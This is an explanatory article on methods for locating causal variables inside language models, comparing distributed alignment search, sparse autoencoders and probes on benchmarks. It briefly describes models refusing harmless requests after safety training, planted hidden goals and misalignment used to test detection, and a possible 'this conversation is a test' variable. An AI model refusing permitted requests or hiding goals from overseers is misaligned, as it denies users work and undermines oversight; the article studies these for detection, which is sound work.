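# Supervised and unsupervised localization of causal variables in language models when the variable is not known in advance

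## What localization is, and what can be unknown

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next by computing long lists of numbers, one layer after another. Localization is the search for the part of those numbers that carries a particular quantity the model computes and then uses, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question or a sign that a request is dangerous. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms of neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys that field for its bearing on safety, starting from the concern that tests of outward behaviour can miss failures such as deception.

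Supervised localization methods need someone to specify the variable in advance, while unsupervised methods need less specification, and sometimes none. The difference matters most to an investigator who suspects that a model has a hidden goal, or deceives in some way nobody has thought of, because they can't specify what to look for.

### Activations, directions and subspaces

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer outputs a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These numbers are the model's activations, and a single entry in the vector is a neuron.

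We can treat the vector as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space combines neurons in fixed proportions, and the point's position along the direction is a single number. Several directions together span a subspace, as two directions span a plane in three-dimensional space.

A network can store a variable along a direction that doesn't match any single neuron. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two inputs and two hidden neurons. The network should answer "true" only when both inputs are 1. Its weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mix of both, and the network answers "true" when the two neurons add up to more than 1.8. On the inputs 0 and 1, the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94. If the first neuron carried the first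 input, overwriting it with its value from a run on 1 and 1, which is 0.60, would make the network answer "true". Instead, the sum is 1.54 and the answer stays "false". The same swap does change the answer to "true" when it is made along the first axis after rotating the coordinates back by 20 degrees, because that axis carries the first input.

A featurizer is any map that rewrites an activation vector in new coordinates. The 20-degree rotation is a very small example. A much larger one is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained without labels to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called the dictionary. A feature is one unit of such a representation, usually one dictionary direction together with its activation, which is the amount of that direction present. A feature is not guaranteed to mean anything. *Causality is Key for Interpretability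 Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature only as a subspace and leaves whether a person can interpret it to be tested by experiment.

### Causal variables and how to test for one

To add 17 and 25 on paper, a person adds 7 and 5, writes down the 2 and carries the 1. The carry is a causal variable, which is a quantity that the adder computes and then uses, so that changing it changes the output in a predictable way. For example, dropping the carry changes the answer from 42 to 32. The whole procedure, in which the units digits determine the carry and the carry is added to the tens digits, is a high-level causal model. When the adder is a neural network, such a model is a hypothesis in the form of a small, human-readable algorithm whose variables may or may not exist inside the network.

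An interchange intervention tests the hypothesis. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrates it with this same sum. The researcher runs the language model on 17 + 25, but replaces the activations that supposedly hold the carry with their values on 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If the hypothesis is right about both the variable and its location, the model should now answer 32. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of inputs, after which the language model gives the output that the high-level causal model predicts.

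The carry also shows that a proposed variable can be hard to find. When Mueller and colleagues searched two models for it, the results for Google's Gemma-2 2B were at chance, and the best score at any layer of Meta's Llama-3.1 8B was 65%. These models may add without using a carry, or they may represent it in a form that no flat subspace captures. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods that used non-linear functions in training did substantially better in a later contest on the same benchmark, which makes the second possibility plausible for localization generally.

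Training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property from a model's activations, takes less compute than swapping activations. High accuracy shows that the property is decodable, but not that the model uses it, because the information may sit in activations that no later step draws on, or an earlier concept may drive both the activations and the behaviour. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested this by removing properties such as part of speech from a model's representations and checking whether its predictions got worse. Good probe performance did not reliably indicate that they would. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a finer scale, using a probe for truth in Gemma-2 9B while the model was under instructions to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They split the probe's direction into SAE features. Deleting features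 that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of answers, against 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. On statements not used to select the features, the gap between the shared and probe-only features shrank to 12% against 8.5%, though the order stayed the same in all five repeats.

### Three states of knowledge

How much of this an investigator can do depends on what they know at the start. They may know the variable, they may know a behaviour but not the variable that causes it, or they may know neither.

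When auditors suspect a hiring model of racial or gender bias, they already know which variables to look for. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports a method that finds directions in the activations correlated with race and gender and neutralizes them while the model judges candidates. Bias typically fell below 1% and always below 2.5%. Some of the bias had not appeared in the model's written reasoning, so an auditor could not have relied on reading that. Specifying the variables in advance guides the search but also narrows it. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) covers 29 models and finds an advantage for female and Black candidates and a penalty for disabled ones. An audit of only race and gender would have missed the penalty.

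An odd refusal is different because the investigator can see and count it but does not know what inside the model causes it. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) produced such refusals on purpose in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They took harmful requests from a safety-training set and had another model remove the harm, so that a question about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally and securely. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 refused under 4% of the cleaned requests. After training on nothing but harmful requests paired with refusals, it refused all the cleaned requests and 96% of even the loosest paraphrases. Something in the harmless part of the wording had become tied to refusal. It could be the topic, the phrasing of a plea for help, or a general resemblance to the training set. In Llama 2, which the researchers trained in a similar way, the harmless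 queries that the model refused were closer to the cleaned requests in its activations than the ones it answered, but this correlation does not identify the variable. Identifying it matters because, as Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a model that refuses because of toxicity itself will probably generalize much better than one that refuses at the mention of a demographic group.

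Researchers can sometimes trace such a behaviour to its cause. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) examined these cases with a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. The descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a native Russian speaker, even before the prompt had offered any plausible clue. In one prompt the only apparent clue was the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed it to "champagne". This led them to look for, and find, training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. By then they had identified a suspected variable, the user's supposed native language,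 and could have used a supervised method to localize it.

A model with a hidden goal may act normally on every prompt an investigator thinks to try, which leaves no behaviour to start from. Researchers therefore work with planted behaviours, which are hidden goals or habits they train into a model so that they can score detection methods against a known answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate one such model to find the root of its misalignment. Agents with the description tool did better than those without it, and could succeed without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment.

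The three states differ in what an investigator can measure. When the variable is known, the investigator can write a high-level causal model and compute IIA. When only the behaviour is known, there is no predicted value to compare against, but the investigator can still delete or alter part of the activations and see whether refusals become rarer. When the behaviour is unknown too, there is no output to score, so the search has to start from the activations or from guesses about what to try.

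*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between tasks where a concept is the input, such as checking whether a text mentions dogs, and tasks where it is the output, such as finding which concepts predict clicks on a headline. A concept is "unknown" here if the investigator doesn't know beforehand that it is the answer, even if the concept itself is familiar. Everyone knows what surprise is, for example, but a researcher may not know that surprise draws clicks. A hidden goal could likewise turn out to be an ordinary concept.

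### Where supervision enters

An investigator can use labels or a hypothesis at three separate steps: building the featurizer, selecting features, and validating the result. A method can therefore be supervised at one step and unsupervised at another. Selecting features means picking the featurizer coordinates that supposedly carry the variable. With an SAE dictionary, this can mean choosing from many thousands of features.

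The methods that Mueller and colleagues compare in *MIB* differ in when they need the high-level causal model. Distributed alignment search (DAS) needs it from the beginning, because it uses gradient descent to learn the linear subspace whose interchange best matches a specified variable. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, needs no labels, and neither does an SAE. But to select the components or features that match the variable, the benchmark trains a mask (a set of on-off switches) to maximize IIA, which requires the high-level causal model.

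| Method in *MIB* | Building the featurizer | Selecting features | Validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | causal model | no separate step | causal model |
| SAE with mask | no labels | causal model | causal model |
| Principal components with mask | no labels | causal model | causal model |
| Single neurons with mask | nothing to build | causal model | causal model |

A method that researchers call unsupervised, then, usually lacks labels only at the first step, and its scores should be read with that in mind. For the position of the right answer in simple multiple-choice questions, Gemma-2 2B gave an IIA of 93% with DAS at the best layer and only 65% with masked SAE features, even though the mask was fitted to that variable. This result counts against using SAEs to find a variable someone can already name. It is almost no evidence about whether an SAE would have helped someone notice the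 variable without being able to name it, because nobody ran that search. Peng and colleagues argue that the best-known negative results on SAEs all come from tasks where the concept is given in advance. They are right about the tasks, but a claim that SAEs succeed at discovery still needs separate evidence.

Selection does not require a causal model. For example, an investigator can read descriptions of the features that are active on a suspicious prompt and choose those that look relevant. Validation is harder to do without a hypothesis, because scoring an intervention requires saying what should happen. The conclusions one may draw also depend on the test. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. If activations at some layer predict refusal, this shows only that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, this shows an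 effect under the conditions tested. It does not show that this is the mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's safeguards.

### What each choice costs

The practical question is what an investigator gives up by specifying a target, and what by not specifying one.

Specifying a target requires guessing the variable correctly, which can easily go wrong. In an example from the survey by Mueller and colleagues, researchers supposed that a network trained on the board game Othello represented pieces as black or white. Later work found that it represented them as "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces", so the representation switched with every turn. A supervised search also needs labelled data that elicit the variable. If the guess is partly wrong, the score gives little help in correcting it. *Bucketing the Good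 Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual workflow can show that a hypothesis is imperfect but not how to improve it.

Without a target, the investigator gets a large collection of candidates instead of one answer. In their survey, Mueller and colleagues describe such methods as largely correlational, so the model may not use the candidates they find. A person or another language model has to describe each candidate, which is slow or expensive and often inaccurate, and Joshi and colleagues note that automatic descriptions can score well even on random structure. More fundamentally, nobody knows a model's true features beforehand, so designers train an SAE to reconstruct activations and hope that useful features result. Joshi and colleagues also cite mathematical results showing that no unsupervised method can guarantee recovery of the underlying variables without some further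 assumption.

An auditor takes only a modest risk by specifying a hiring bias that already has a name, as long as they remember that other biases may exist. For an odd refusal, it is unclear whether to specify a variable, and a wrong guess may be worse than a long list of candidates. An investigator looking for a hidden goal cannot specify anything until a search or a lucky prompt has produced a candidate.

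## Searching for a variable that has been specified

Suppose an investigator believes that a model carries the one when it adds, and wants to find where the model represents the carry. Distributed alignment search (DAS) treats this as an optimization problem. It searches the subspaces at one place in the network for the one whose interchange makes the network behave most like the high-level causal model. Geiger and colleagues proposed DAS because earlier methods tested groups of neurons one by one, which takes too long in a large network and fails when a variable is spread over neurons that also represent other variables.

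### The swap and the loss

The investigator first picks a site, usually one layer and one token position, and a subspace size k. Each training pair consists of a base input, whose run the investigator will alter, and a source input, which supplies the replacement values. The network processes both inputs, producing activation vectors b for the base and s for the source at the chosen site.

A rotation R rewrites both vectors in new coordinates. The investigator copies the first k coordinates of the rotated source over those of the rotated base, rotates the result back, and lets the network finish its run on the base input from there. In one line:

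b′ = R⁻¹((1 − m) ∘ Rb + m ∘ Rs)

Here m is a list of k ones followed by zeros, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The same operation can be written without the rotation as b′ = b + UUᵀ(s − b), where the columns of U are the k directions that span the subspace. This adds to the base only the part of the difference between source and base that lies in the subspace. Only those k directions affect the result, so Mueller and colleagues don't train the rest of the matrix.

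We can work through an example by hand with the two-neuron network from the previous section, which rotates its inputs by 20 degrees and should answer "true" only for 1 and 1. The base inputs are 0 and 1, which give neuron values of (−0.34, 0.94), and the source inputs are 1 and 0, which give (0.94, 0.34). The right answer is "false" for both. If we move only the first input from source to base, the causal model has 1 and 1 and answers "true". In the network, the direction (0.94, 0.34) carries the first input. The source values minus the base values are (1.28, −0.60), and the part of this difference along that direction is also (0.94, 0.34). Adding that part to the base values gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88. This is above the network's threshold of 1.8, so the network answers "true" as well. Copying both neurons from the source would have given the source's answer, "false".

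In this network we can read the right rotation off the weights. In a language model we can't, so DAS starts from a random rotation and improves it by gradient descent on the loss

L(R) = −Σ log P(y′ | b′)

The sum runs over the training pairs. For each pair, y′ is the high-level causal model's output on the base input when the chosen variable takes its value from the source input. P is the probability that the network assigns to y′ after the swap. The network's weights are frozen, so training can change only which part of the activations is swapped. IIA is the share of pairs on which the network's answer after the swap equals y′.

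### The label needs a hypothesis

If the variable is the carry, the sum is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, then y′ is 32. The carry in the source is 0, so the units digit is still 2 and the tens digit is 1 + 2 = 3.

The number 32 appears in neither input and is the correct answer to neither sum. It comes entirely from the hypothesis that there is a carry. Someone with a different hypothesis would write a different label for the same two inputs:

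| Hypothesized variable | Its value in 30 + 47 | Required output for 17 + 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | 0 | 32 |
| Units digit of the second number | 7 | 44 |
| Tens digit of the first number | 3 | 62 |
| The whole sum | 77 | 77 |

This is where DAS uses prior knowledge. Without a hypothesized variable, a researcher can't fill in the last column, so there is no loss to minimize. Gradient descent compares rotations by scoring them against the same labels, so it can't move from the carry to the units digit, which would change the labels. To compare two variables, a researcher has to write down both causal models and run the search twice.

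Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, tested four causal models of how Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, decides whether a price falls between two bounds. The first checks the price against the lower bound and leaves the rest for later, the second checks each bound separately, the third compares the price's distance from the midpoint with half the width of the range, and the fourth treats the range as a single unit. All four procedures always give the right answer, so Alpaca's answers alone could not distinguish them, but interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) could. For the two procedures that check the price against a bound, IIA reached at least 85%, which was Alpaca's own accuracy on the task. For the other two, it peaked at around 72%, compared with about 60% for a random rotation. This is good evidence that Alpaca represents something like a boundary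 check, although the search only ranked the candidates that the researchers had supplied.

### Choosing where to look and how large a subspace to use

The investigator must also choose the site and the subspace size, but these choices are less demanding because the investigator can try many values against the same labels. Geiger and colleagues show how much these choices matter, using a small network trained to report whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The causal model has two variables, one for whether each pair matches. In a version with 16 neurons per layer, DAS at the first layer reached an IIA of 88% with the smallest subspace they tried and 100% with the largest. At the second layer it never exceeded 57%, and at the third it was at chance, 50%. A brute-force search over groups of whole neurons in the first layer found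 nothing better than 60%. An investigator who had tried only the third layer, or searched only over whole neurons, might therefore have concluded that the network doesn't compute the two variables.

Finding the right size by trial is slow. For a vector of 1,024 numbers, DAS would in principle need a separate run for every size from 1 to 1,024. Boundless DAS, the version that Wu and colleagues used on Alpaca, learns the size along with the rotation. It replaces the fixed list m with a soft one, whose entry for coordinate i is

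mᵢ = sigmoid((i − start)/β) × sigmoid((end − i)/β)

The sigmoid is a smooth step from 0 to 1, so the entries are close to 1 between the two boundaries and close to 0 elsewhere. Because the steps are smooth, gradient descent can shift the boundaries. During training β shrinks towards zero and the steps sharpen, until each coordinate is either in the subspace or out of it. The investigator therefore doesn't have to choose the size of the subspace, but the labels are unaffected, so a person still has to specify the variable.

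### Reading a high score

A high IIA does not by itself show that the network uses the variable, because DAS searches a very large space. Geiger and colleagues tested this by running DAS on networks with random weights, which answered the matching task at chance. Training DAS could not raise IIA when the hidden layer was small, but it did when the layer was far wider than the 16-number input. A wide enough layer has so much random structure that some of it happens to push the output the right way.

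Controls can catch some of this. On Alpaca, Wu and colleagues also trained the search at the token just before the first digit of the price, where the model cannot yet have compared the price with the bounds. They compared every score with that of a random rotation. Testing on inputs not used in training helps detect overfitting, as it does with any fitted model.

A subspace can have a perfect IIA and still store something other than the specified variable. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, an older language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They specified a variable for whether one word entails the other, and DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 100%. A second rotation, trained inside that subspace, split it into two parts, one for each word. BERT stored the two words there, and a later step could compute the entailment from them. In the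 matching network, the same test failed to recover the identity of an object, with IIA near 50%, so that network does seem to store the relation itself. Few studies run this second test, but it is worth running whenever the exact meaning of the variable matters.

### What the specification buys

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, compares DAS with methods that build their featurizer without labels. Its simplest multiple-choice prompts contain a statement that a box is brown, a question about the box's colour, and four colours labelled with letters. The hypothesis is that the model first computes the position of the right option, a number from 1 to 4, and then retrieves the letter at that position.

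To tell position and letter apart, the researchers need sources that differ from the base in both. Say the base labels its options A to D and the right one is fourth. In the source, the right option is second and its label is K. If the swapped subspace holds the position, the model should answer B, the base's letter for the second option. If the subspace holds the letter, the model should answer K. The benchmark also includes sources that change only one of the two, and it averages over all the sources. It leaves out any pair in which the model gets either question wrong before the swap.

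The letter is a poor test of a localization method because it is the model's output. Copying the whole vector at the last layer is guaranteed to transfer it, and on Gemma-2 2B this swap reaches 100% at its best layer. The position is a more informative test because it is an intermediate step.

For the label-free featurizers, MIB uses a mask to select which coordinates to swap. In the formula for the swap, DAS keeps m fixed and trains R, while masking trains m and keeps the featurizer fixed (an SAE, a set of principal components or the plain neurons). The entries of m start as fractions and gradually become ones and zeros. The loss is the same as for DAS, with the same labels from the same causal model.

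The second task comes from *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for separating the attributes of an entity. MIB uses cities as the entities and continent, country and language as the attributes. Suppose the base prompt asks for the continent of Paris and the source is a sentence about Tokyo. Swapping in the continent subspace from the source should make the model answer "Asia". If the base prompt asks for the language of Paris, the same swap should leave the answer as "French". Half of the base prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half about another, so moving too much information lowers the score as much as moving too little.

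The table gives the results for Gemma-2 2B from the version of the benchmark published at ICML in July 2025. The first number is the mean IIA across layers, and the number in brackets is the IIA at the best layer. Both are percentages.

| Method | Position of the right answer | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 75 (85) |
| Mask on neurons | 63 (84) | 66 (71) |
| Mask on principal components | 52 (81) | 63 (70) |
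| Mask on SAE features | 51 (65) | 64 (72) |
| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 48 (62) |

DAS scores highest in every column. The best-layer figures are somewhat inflated for every method, since each is the highest of many scores. The multiple-choice test set has only 50 questions, so a gap of a few points there may be noise, but the 28-point gap between DAS and SAE features almost certainly isn't.

DAS and the masked methods both use the specified variable, so the gap between them does not measure the value of knowing it. DAS gains about 14 points of mean IIA over masked neurons for the position and 9 for the continent because it uses the labels to build directions, not just to choose among existing ones. The whole-vector method uses the causal model least, since the labels decide only which token position to report. DAS gains 33 points over that method for the position and 27 for the continent,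 and these gains are closer to the value of specifying the variable.

Surprisingly, masked SAE features do worse than swapping the whole vector for the position variable, 65% against 77% at their best layers. This is probably partly because an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, and MIB always leaves the base run's reconstruction error in place during the swap. If some of the information about position lies in that error, no choice of features can move it. DAS doesn't have this problem because it uses a rotation, which loses no information.

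Mueller and colleagues suspect that having only about 100 training questions hurt the principal components, but more data doesn't bring SAE features level with neurons on the position variable. MIB also tests this variable on grade-school science questions, with over 2,000 for training. There the principal components recover and score about the same as neurons, 64 (81) against 63 (80), while SAE features score 54 (70) and DAS scores 76 (88). The size of the gap depends on the variable, and for the continent, SAE features and neurons are practically level. Mueller and colleagues' overall conclusion, that SAE features are no better than neurons for locating known variables, fairly summarizes the results.

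None of these scores measures discovery, because a mask trained on the position labels selected the SAE features. An investigator who had never thought of the position would have to use a weaker criterion and would probably choose worse features. But they might need only one recognizable feature to think of the position, even if swapping that feature alone gave a poor IIA.

### Later attempts to beat DAS

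DAS was the best baseline in MIB, but extensions of it have scored higher on some variables. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes two, both submitted by one team. Both pass the rotated activations through a non-linear function during training, and one also adds a small neural network. On Llama-3.1 8B, mean IIA for the continent rose from 75% to 84%, and IIA at the best layer rose from 83% to 89%. For the position of the right answer, the version with the extra network raised the mean from 77% to 81%. For the carry, which DAS had mostly failed to find, the simpler version made no difference. The team didn't submit results for Gemma-2, so the DAS figures in the table above still stand for that model.

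These gains are hard to interpret because a flexible non-linear map could compute the variable itself from the raw information about the input, and so score well even if the model never computes it. A rotation can only pick out something already in the activations. Probes have the same problem, and the organizers call for more controls before concluding that the new featurizers isolate variables the model uses. The version with the extra network did no better on the city attributes than the simpler one, so most of the gain there does not depend on the most flexible map. This still doesn't settle whether the model uses the variables. For an auditor who needs to know what the model itself computes, the lower score from plain DAS may be more useful.

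### Known concepts in a sparse dictionary

Two other large comparisons also went badly for SAEs. Both start from named concepts, as MIB does, which limits what they imply about discovery.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a tweet expresses happiness. For each task, they trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2 9B. For the sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes, they used the labels to select the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then fitted a simple classifier to those features. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations.

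Kantamneni and colleagues then imitated a practitioner who tries every method, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and uses it on new examples. With plenty of balanced data, this practitioner would choose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but having that option would slightly lower average test performance. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when labels are scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong, because a few meaningful features should be harder to overfit than thousands of neurons. They found no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. When the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, for instance by being in another language, SAE probes often generalized worse than an ordinary classifier. These results concern decoding a concept, so they don't show whether the model uses it. Still, a dictionary that had cleanly separated the model's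 concepts should have had some advantage.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) added a causal test. It measured how well different methods detect a concept in text and how well they steer, which means changing a model's activations so that its output takes on the concept. A steered response had to be fluent, follow the user's instruction and include the concept, and a low score on any of these lowered the total. The experiments covered Gemma-2 2B and 9B, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE features, so the SAE dictionary should have had a feature for every one.

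SAEs nevertheless did worse on both tests than difference-in-means, one of the simplest supervised methods. It takes the average activation over examples with the concept, subtracts the average over examples without it, and uses the result as the direction. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues gave the supervised methods 144 labelled examples per concept. Another language model wrote the half that contain the concept, at very little cost, and the other half are ordinary responses from the model to be steered. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, which is further training of the model itself.

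A bad score in this test could mean that the feature is poor or that its published description is wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, produced evidence that descriptions are a large part of the problem. They ignored the published descriptions and matched features to the tags that users had put on their posts in Stack Exchange forums. For example, a feature received the tag "baseball" if it was active in posts with that tag and rarely active in others. They also filtered for features with a strong effect on the model's output and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. On Gemma-2 9B, features from several of the forums then steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute, but prompting still worked better. The filter for effect on output contributed only modestly, so matching features to tags accounted for much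 of the performance.

This only partly corrects *AxBench*. Prompting also improved with the new labels, which suggests that forum tags are easier concepts than the original descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags. Their result shows that some SAE features steer well once labelled data have been used to identify them. An investigator with labelled examples of a particular concept may find no good feature for it in the dictionary, and could compute a difference-in-means direction from those examples instead.

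## What happens when the specified variable is wrong or incomplete

If the investigator specifies the wrong variable, DAS may return a low score that has several possible causes, or a high score for a subspace the model never uses. Even if the specified variable is correct, DAS does not examine the model's other variables.

### When the search finds nothing

The search for the carry is the clearest failure in MIB. In the April 2025 preprint, Mueller and colleagues report a mean IIA for DAS of 31% on Gemma-2 2B and 52% on Llama-3.1 8B. These figures look better than they are because a swap that did nothing would score about 25%. Half of the sources in the test are random sums, and half of those have the same carry as the base, so in those cases the model only has to repeat its ordinary answer. Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1 and none in Gemma-2. They think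 the models differ because Llama-3.1 represents a number such as 17 as one token, while Gemma-2 uses a separate token for each digit.

The model may have no carry variable, it may represent the carry non-linearly, or the search may have covered the wrong token positions. At each layer, the search covered only two positions, the end of the second number and the end of the prompt. A model could hold the carry elsewhere or spread it over several positions.

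A low DAS score doesn't show why the search failed, because it is only the best result found among linear subspaces, at the chosen sites, for one set of labels. The variable may not exist, it may exist outside what was searched, or gradient descent may have missed a subspace that works. Repeating the search with more data would rule out only the last possibility.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the variable, either. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied carries in Olmo-3 7B, an open model, at successive stages of its training. Probes could read the carry from the activations. Dalton then used Boundless DAS to change the carry into one column of a sum, choosing pairs of sums in which only that column's digit should change. The model gave the predicted answer on 1 of 64 held-out pairs at the earliest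 stage and 8 of 64 at the final one. Dalton lists as possible reasons non-linear or distributed storage, a badly chosen site, poor optimization, and the model not using carries at all. The probe results are compatible with all of these, since a probe that can read the digits may compute the carry from them.

An auditor who searches for a variable such as "this conversation is a test" and gets a chance-level score has learned very little about whether the model has such a variable. An intermediate score can be more useful, because the pattern of failures may be evidence of a missing variable.

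### When the swap works for the wrong reason

A swap can also change the output as predicted while using a subspace that plays no part in the model's normal computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes a number x, sets three hidden units to x, 0 and x, and adds them with weights of 0, 2 and 1, so it outputs x. Only the third unit contributes to this output. The first varies with the input, but its weight of 0 keeps it from affecting the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

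Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, which gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third unit produces (1, 0, 5) and the correct output of 5. We can also swap along the direction that mixes the first two units equally. The source exceeds the base by 4 on the first unit and by 0 on the second, and projecting this difference onto the mixed direction gives 2 on each. Adding that to the base gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. This swap scores as well as swapping the third unit, although it never changes that unit, which carries the signal in a normal run. It uses the difference in the first unit to change the second, which affects the output but stays constant in a normal run.

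Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small. In their test sentences, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". They specified a variable for the order of the two names and used DAS to find a direction for it in one of the model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token's vector separately. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributed almost nothing to the task, but swapping activations along the direction closed 46.7% of the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. The effect fell to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect any later step. Swapping the whole MLP's activations slightly widened the gap.

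By contrast, a swap along a direction in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, reversed the model's preference on average. Removing the corresponding part of that direction made little difference.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the removal test can also reject a direction that the network really uses. In the three-unit network, the third unit alone carries the signal. But some combinations of the second and third units cancel out in the output, and the third unit points partly along one of them. With that part removed, the swap from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit fails the test.

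Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. Swapping along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model gets 91.6% of the sentences right, so by the usual standard the search failed. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a signal and that three components with an effect of this size would together be enough to change the answer.

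Wu and colleagues' reply is right about the removal test, and anyone relying on IIA would have rejected the MLP direction. However, Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' view that such directions simply show how the network works. The disagreement matters less in practice because both groups found a much better direction in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend searching.

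A high score in the residual stream can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) returned to the carry in Llama-3.1 8B and gave DAS slightly more freedom by letting it stretch and skew two of the coordinates after the rotation. The search found a plane in which swaps altered the tens digit much as the carry hypothesis predicts. But deleting the plane only reduced the model's accuracy on two-digit sums from 99.1% to 98.8%.

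Inside the plane, one direction separated sums that carry from sums that don't, and a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. The learned map had joined the two. The same method could also use the carry to change answers by amounts other than 10, which no carrying algorithm would do. Models can sometimes compensate for a deletion, so the small drop in accuracy isn't proof on its own, but together these results are strong evidence that Llama-3.1 doesn't use this plane to add. An investigator who responded to the original failure by trying a more flexible map would have concluded that the model uses a mechanism it probably doesn't have.

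### When the map can fit almost anything

A search that allows very flexible maps can confirm a wrong hypothesis. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task, some reversible function of the activations matches the two with perfect IIA.

Two of the assumptions explain why. One is that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so the activations contain enough information to determine the value of any variable. The other is that, for every possible output, each layer has some activation vector that produces it. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore compute the variable's value and then supply a replacement vector that produces the output the hypothesis requires.

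The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues also trained non-linear maps. They used the task of matching pairs of objects with which Geiger and colleagues had introduced DAS. Linear maps again did much worse at the third layer, but a non-linear map did almost perfectly at every layer. Even when the network's weights were random, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80%.

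They repeated the exercise on Pythia, a family of small open language models, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. Non-linear maps fitted the hypothesized algorithm almost perfectly to models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the largest map did about equally well before and after that point. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model.

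Flexible maps have limits in practice. On Pythia, IIA was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. In the matching network, IIA stayed near 50% even with the non-linear map for the hypothesis that the network stores the first object. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited capacity.

Allowing only linear maps avoids much of this problem, but it rules out any variable that the model stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between the two risks. Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that early answers required only some mapping between the system's states and the computation's. Critics replied that this was too easy to satisfy.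 Geiger and colleagues suggest considering generalization and prediction when deciding which mappings to accept.

An investigator who doesn't know the variable and tries guesses until one fits is especially likely to accept a wrong one. If each wrong guess has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 independent wrong guesses passes is about 64%. There are usually more attempts than guesses, because each guess can be tested with different sites, subspace sizes and maps. A more flexible map also makes each wrong guess more likely to pass, and in the extreme case the first guess always passes. The investigator would then probably stop and accept whatever they suspected at the start. To guard against this, investigators should choose the type of map in advance, count every search they run, and keep some data back to test only the final candidate.

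### Variables that nobody specified

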